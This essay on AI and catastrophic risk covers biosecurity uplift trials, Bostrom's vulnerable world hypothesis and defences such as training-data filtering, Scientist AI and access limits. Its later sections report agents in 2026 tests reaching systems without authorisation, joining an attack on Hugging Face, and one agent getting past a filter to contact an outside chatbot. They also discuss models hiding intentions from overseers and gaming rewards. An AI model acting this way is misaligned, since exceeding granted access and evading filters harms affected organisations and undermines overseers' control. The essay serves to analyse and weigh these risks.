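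AI systems are good at shortening searches. Suppose a person has 10,000 untested ideas, five of which would work, and can test one a month. In random order, it would take about 1,667 tries on average to find one that works, or 139 years. If a model narrows the list to 50 ideas that include all five, the average falls to between eight and nine tries, or less than a year, whether the person is looking for a medicine or a poison.

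*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected towards toxicity. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some of them new. These were only predictions, and somebody would have to make and test the molecules to find out which were right. According to the review, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory.

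### An urn of inventions

Bostrom later asked whether some discoveries might be too dangerous for any society like ours to survive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

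Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep such a discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish their work, he would have had to explain why, and each explanation would have spread the secret further. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky, because nobody knew beforehand that this would be the case.

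Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output lasting over a decade.

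Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem. Suppose people have made 100 inventions powerful enough to matter. If each had a 5% chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing none would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a rate that high is very unlikely given our survival. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of drawing none would be about 37%, and survival would be unsurprising. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

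If AI speeds up discovery, both harmful and beneficial discoveries will come sooner. The beneficial ones include defences against the harms of earlier discoveries, such as vaccines and better detectors of disease. The order matters a great deal, because a defence that arrives five years after the weapon may be too late, and nothing about AI ensures that the defence comes first.

Bostrom's general remedy would be stronger world governance and surveillance that could stop dangerous acts anywhere as they happen. This could itself cause a catastrophe. He had earlier warned in *Information Hazards* that monitoring technology might make possible new and permanent forms of totalitarian rule, perhaps worldwide. A population that accepted such a system would certainly lose its freedom, even though the invention it was guarding against may not exist.

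### How much does AI help a beginner?

Between dangerous knowledge and a catastrophe there are at least four steps.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A system finds or gathers dangerous knowledge | Good for predictions on a computer, much weaker for results confirmed in a laboratory |
| Somebody who wants to do harm gets hold of it | Plausible, since many tools are free to download, but nobody knows how many people would use them this way |
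| That person manages the practical work | Little sign of a large benefit to beginners, and less known about people with training |
| Defences fail and the harm spreads widely | No case involving AI |

Researchers have studied the practical work most carefully. By early 2025, AI models were doing better than specialists on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A beginner might still be unable to use such answers in a laboratory.

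*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked with harmless materials on five tasks that together resembled part of a virologist's work. The researchers told them what to achieve, but not how to do it or which of the available materials they would need. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

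In the main test, four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts. According to Hong and colleagues, those who made forecasts had expected higher success rates, 27% with AI and 12% without.

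AI may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected it only 36% of the time. The AI group also did better on several other measures. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the step. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

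Whether a factor of 1.4 matters depends on how many people try. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that 1,000 people each had one chance in 10,000 of succeeding at something terrible. The chance that at least one succeeded would be about 9.5%. If AI made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would rise to about 13%. If AI also encouraged ten times as many people to try, it would be about 75%. A trial that recruits and pays its participants can miss this part of the danger, because it doesn't measure how many more people would try. Hong and colleagues did find that AI helped people get started.

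Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of such tasks. Chan and colleagues report that the novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

AI developers now run tests of this kind before they release a model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November test in which novices had five hours to plan a dangerous laboratory project using either Beam, a new model, or Kimi K3, an older one. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The test cannot support that conclusion because the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody did any laboratory work. It also compared two AI models with each other, which cannot show how much either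 one helps compared with having no AI.

### An AI that watches the work

Participants in both groups of Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as keeping equipment sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are better learned from a demonstration than from text. This raises the question of whether an AI system with a camera could teach such tacit skills.

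*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes smart glasses that send clips of a scientist's work to an AI model every five to ten seconds. The model compares the clips with the written procedure and warns the wearer about mistakes. On recordings of real laboratory work, the leading general-purpose models scored only about 2 out of 5 for spotting errors. A model that the team trained on laboratory videos was more than 90% accurate at detecting errors in recordings that were not in its training data.

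Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports that junior scientists got results like those of experts after one week with the glasses. Le Cong, who leads the project, made that judgment about one procedure in his own laboratory. The paper describes no comparison group that practiced for a week without the glasses. Junior scientists, unlike Hong's participants, are also already familiar with laboratory work.

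Results from other groups are mixed. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025), a study of microchip manufacturing, a novice with camera-based guidance matched an expert at one process within a single session. But *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, started with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, then dropped it. Volunteers found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

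Better cameras and models will probably solve such problems, which would make the result of Hong's trial less reassuring. But errors of knowledge were also an obstacle, along with a lack of tacit skill. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Many people failed to assemble DNA, partly because the AI models suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Newer models may make fewer such errors even without a camera.

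People who already have some training may be more dangerous than beginners. Chan and colleagues expect them to gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. An insider at a laboratory also has equipment and permission to use it. But there are far fewer such people, and we can't tell from Hong's trial how much AI would help them.

### When the system knows more than its overseers

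The other danger is that an AI could cause a catastrophe without any person intending harm. In *That Alien Message*, the humans, who stand for an AI, think much faster than the aliens and hide how much they have understood. The aliens suspect nothing until it is too late to stop them.

A real system would have to meet several conditions to cause a catastrophe. First, it would have to know something important that its overseers did not. SleepFM already meets this condition in a limited way, because it can predict illnesses from patterns that no doctor can describe. But knowing more than others is common and usually harmless. Car mechanics, for example, know far more about brakes than their customers do, and they almost never use that knowledge to hurt them.

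The system would also need a goal that conflicted with its overseers' wishes. AI models sometimes pursue measured rewards in ways nobody wanted, but finding a loophole in a puzzle is very different from planning against humanity. The system would then have to hide what it was doing. Researchers have trained models to keep secrets, and some models have disguised their shortcuts as honest answers, but nobody has caught a system hiding a discovery it made using sensor data. A system that hid its discoveries well would leave little evidence, so the absence of a known case is only mildly reassuring.

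Finally, it would need a way to act. In 2026, several AI agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests. METR reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. These incidents involved digital access, not cameras or other physical sensing.

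The incidents are good evidence that agents can reach systems their developers meant to keep them away from, but much weaker evidence that agents have hostile goals. METR thought that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, which resembles reward gaming more than a bid for power. Still, OpenAI's report shows that the company did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended. An attack on something more important than a scoring program could do a lot of damage in that time.

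Bostrom described a related danger in *Information Hazards*. A superintelligence that could communicate only through text might still hack its way out or persuade someone to help it, then use people or robots to act in the physical world. On this view, a system's intelligence and goals matter more than the tools it starts with.

### The case for doubting a catastrophe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, dispute this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Power depends on money, equipment, legal authority and other people's cooperation, and an AI system mostly has only what people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to give AI systems power slowly, especially in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. They also expect small failures to expose dangerous systems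 early. For example, a purchasing program that would cause a catastrophe to get more paperclips would probably cheat a supplier first, and its owner would switch it off.

As titotal argued, the need for experiments also supports the sceptics, because somebody might notice the tests of a new weapon. This applies whether a human attacker follows an AI's advice or an AI acts alone.

Institutions can also adapt. Companies that make DNA to order check whether customers are asking for something dangerous. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* that proteins redesigned by AI could get past some of the programs used for these checks. No attacker was known to have used this weakness when they found it, and they warned the programs' developers before publishing. Updated versions caught many more of the redesigned proteins, but not all of them.

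Defenders of the catastrophe argument can answer each of these points. An AI system may gain power that nobody meant to give it, as the agents in the 2026 tests did when they broke into other organisations' computers. It can also pay or persuade people to act for it. Experiments slow the development of a new weapon, but an attack on computers can use known methods, and the attacker can see within seconds whether it has worked. Commercial laboratories will run many biological tests for customers, and their staff may see only a small part of the project.

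Small failures might not provide enough warning if Byrnes is right that a capable agent could hide its intentions until nobody can stop it. Such an agent would have to be fairly sophisticated, and cruder ones would probably fail visibly first. It is unclear whether developers would learn the right lesson from those failures or just train their agents to avoid getting caught.

Adaptation works best when people can survive the first mistake. Air travel became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers corrected the fault. Waiting for a disaster before correcting the fault would be terrible if the disaster killed a billion people, and correction would be impossible if it ended human control. The severity of such catastrophes is a good reason to prepare for them even though they are unlikely, but it does not raise their probability.

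The incidents of 2026 support both sides to some extent. The agents gained access nobody had granted them, which counts against the idea that people control how much power an AI has. But people found out, stopped the agents and changed the tests, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Nobody knows whether people would do as well against a more capable system that was trying to evade them.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

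One way to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading is to prevent AI models from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing documents related to biological threats from the training text, then training language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

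The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. This resistance is valuable for open models, which anyone can download and retrain. However, when the researchers supplied the missing information in a prompt, the models could use it. A filtered model with a search engine may therefore be little safer than an unfiltered one.

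Filtering also works less well for some kinds of model. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA sequences instead of text, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers trained it further on such viruses and gave it a modest ability to make predictions about them. Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough on its own.

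A system that can run experiments might learn what its developers left out of its training text. OpenAI has described work in which a model proposed changes to a common laboratory procedure, scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to propose more. The procedure became 79 times as efficient, and some of the changes were new. This shows that a model can improve on what its training text contained. But the model had already read a lot of biology, so the result does not show that a filtered model could recover a whole missing subject. Better evidence would come from removing a harmless subject from a model's training text and testing whether the model could recover it through experiments.

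The main drawback of filtering is that it also removes useful knowledge. Suppose a collection has 500 million documents, 100,000 of them hazardous, and a filter removes 99% of the hazardous ones and 1% of the rest. The filter would leave 1,000 hazardous documents and remove about 5 million harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones would probably concern medicine and biology, so the model would be less useful to people who develop vaccines.

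Filtering has a more basic limit for systems that learn from sensors. Developers can remove documents about a known danger, but they can't filter sensor data for a dangerous pattern that nobody has noticed.

### A system that explains but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose building an AI that has no goals in the world, which they call Scientist AI. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would answer questions by weighing those theories, and would give the uncertainty of each answer. The training objective would not depend on what happened after the system gave an answer, so training would not reward it for influencing people.

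Bengio and his colleagues want scientists to use Scientist AI for research, including on how to build more powerful AI safely. It could also check AI agents' plans and block dangerous ones. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a chemical plant. A theory with a 90% chance of being right predicts no danger, while a rival theory with a 10% chance predicts a 2% risk of an explosion. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%. If the owners had set a limit of 0.01%, Scientist AI would block the change, while a system that used only the most likely theory would allow it.

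The 2025 paper proposes Scientist AI but does not test a working version. The system's safety would depend on whether its answers were honest, and the problem of the diamond in the vault shows how hard it is to train for honesty. People could also turn the system back into an agent with a simple program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve some goal and carries out that action. Because a truthful answer can be an information hazard, Scientist AI would do more to prevent an AI from acting against its overseers than to stop a person from misusing its answers.

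Restricting a system to observation would also limit what it could learn. It could not settle some questions of cause and effect, as with the radiator log. It could suggest an experiment, but people would have to decide whether to run it. This would let them refuse a dangerous one, but it would also slow the research, and a company that let its agents experiment freely might get ahead.

### Limiting sensors and connections

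A simpler precaution is to give a system only the access it needs. An agent that designs mixtures for a laboratory needs the measurements from each round and a way to send its next designs, but not corridor cameras, staff email or an open internet connection. A program like the one that screened GPT-5's designs in the Ginkgo project could reject orders for hazardous materials, although it would recognise only the hazards its developers had thought of.

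Access limits reduce what an ordinary program can do, but capable agents can get round them. On 20 September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter meant to block its internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Large numbers of agents make this harder to prevent. If a filter stops 99.99% of forbidden requests and the agents make a million, 100 will get through. Physically disconnecting the computers is safer than filtering, but people still have to read the system's answers, and it could persuade them to do something harmful.

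After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with tools. An agent without tools cannot run a laboratory, search the scientific literature or do most of the work that companies want to sell, so there will be constant pressure to restore its access to them.

Removing sensors can also make a system perform worse. A model that predicts disease from sleep recordings may become less accurate without the heart trace, and a robot with fewer cameras may bump into people. Developers could limit this loss in performance by removing sensors that reveal a lot about the overseers and little about the task, such as the microphone in the control room.
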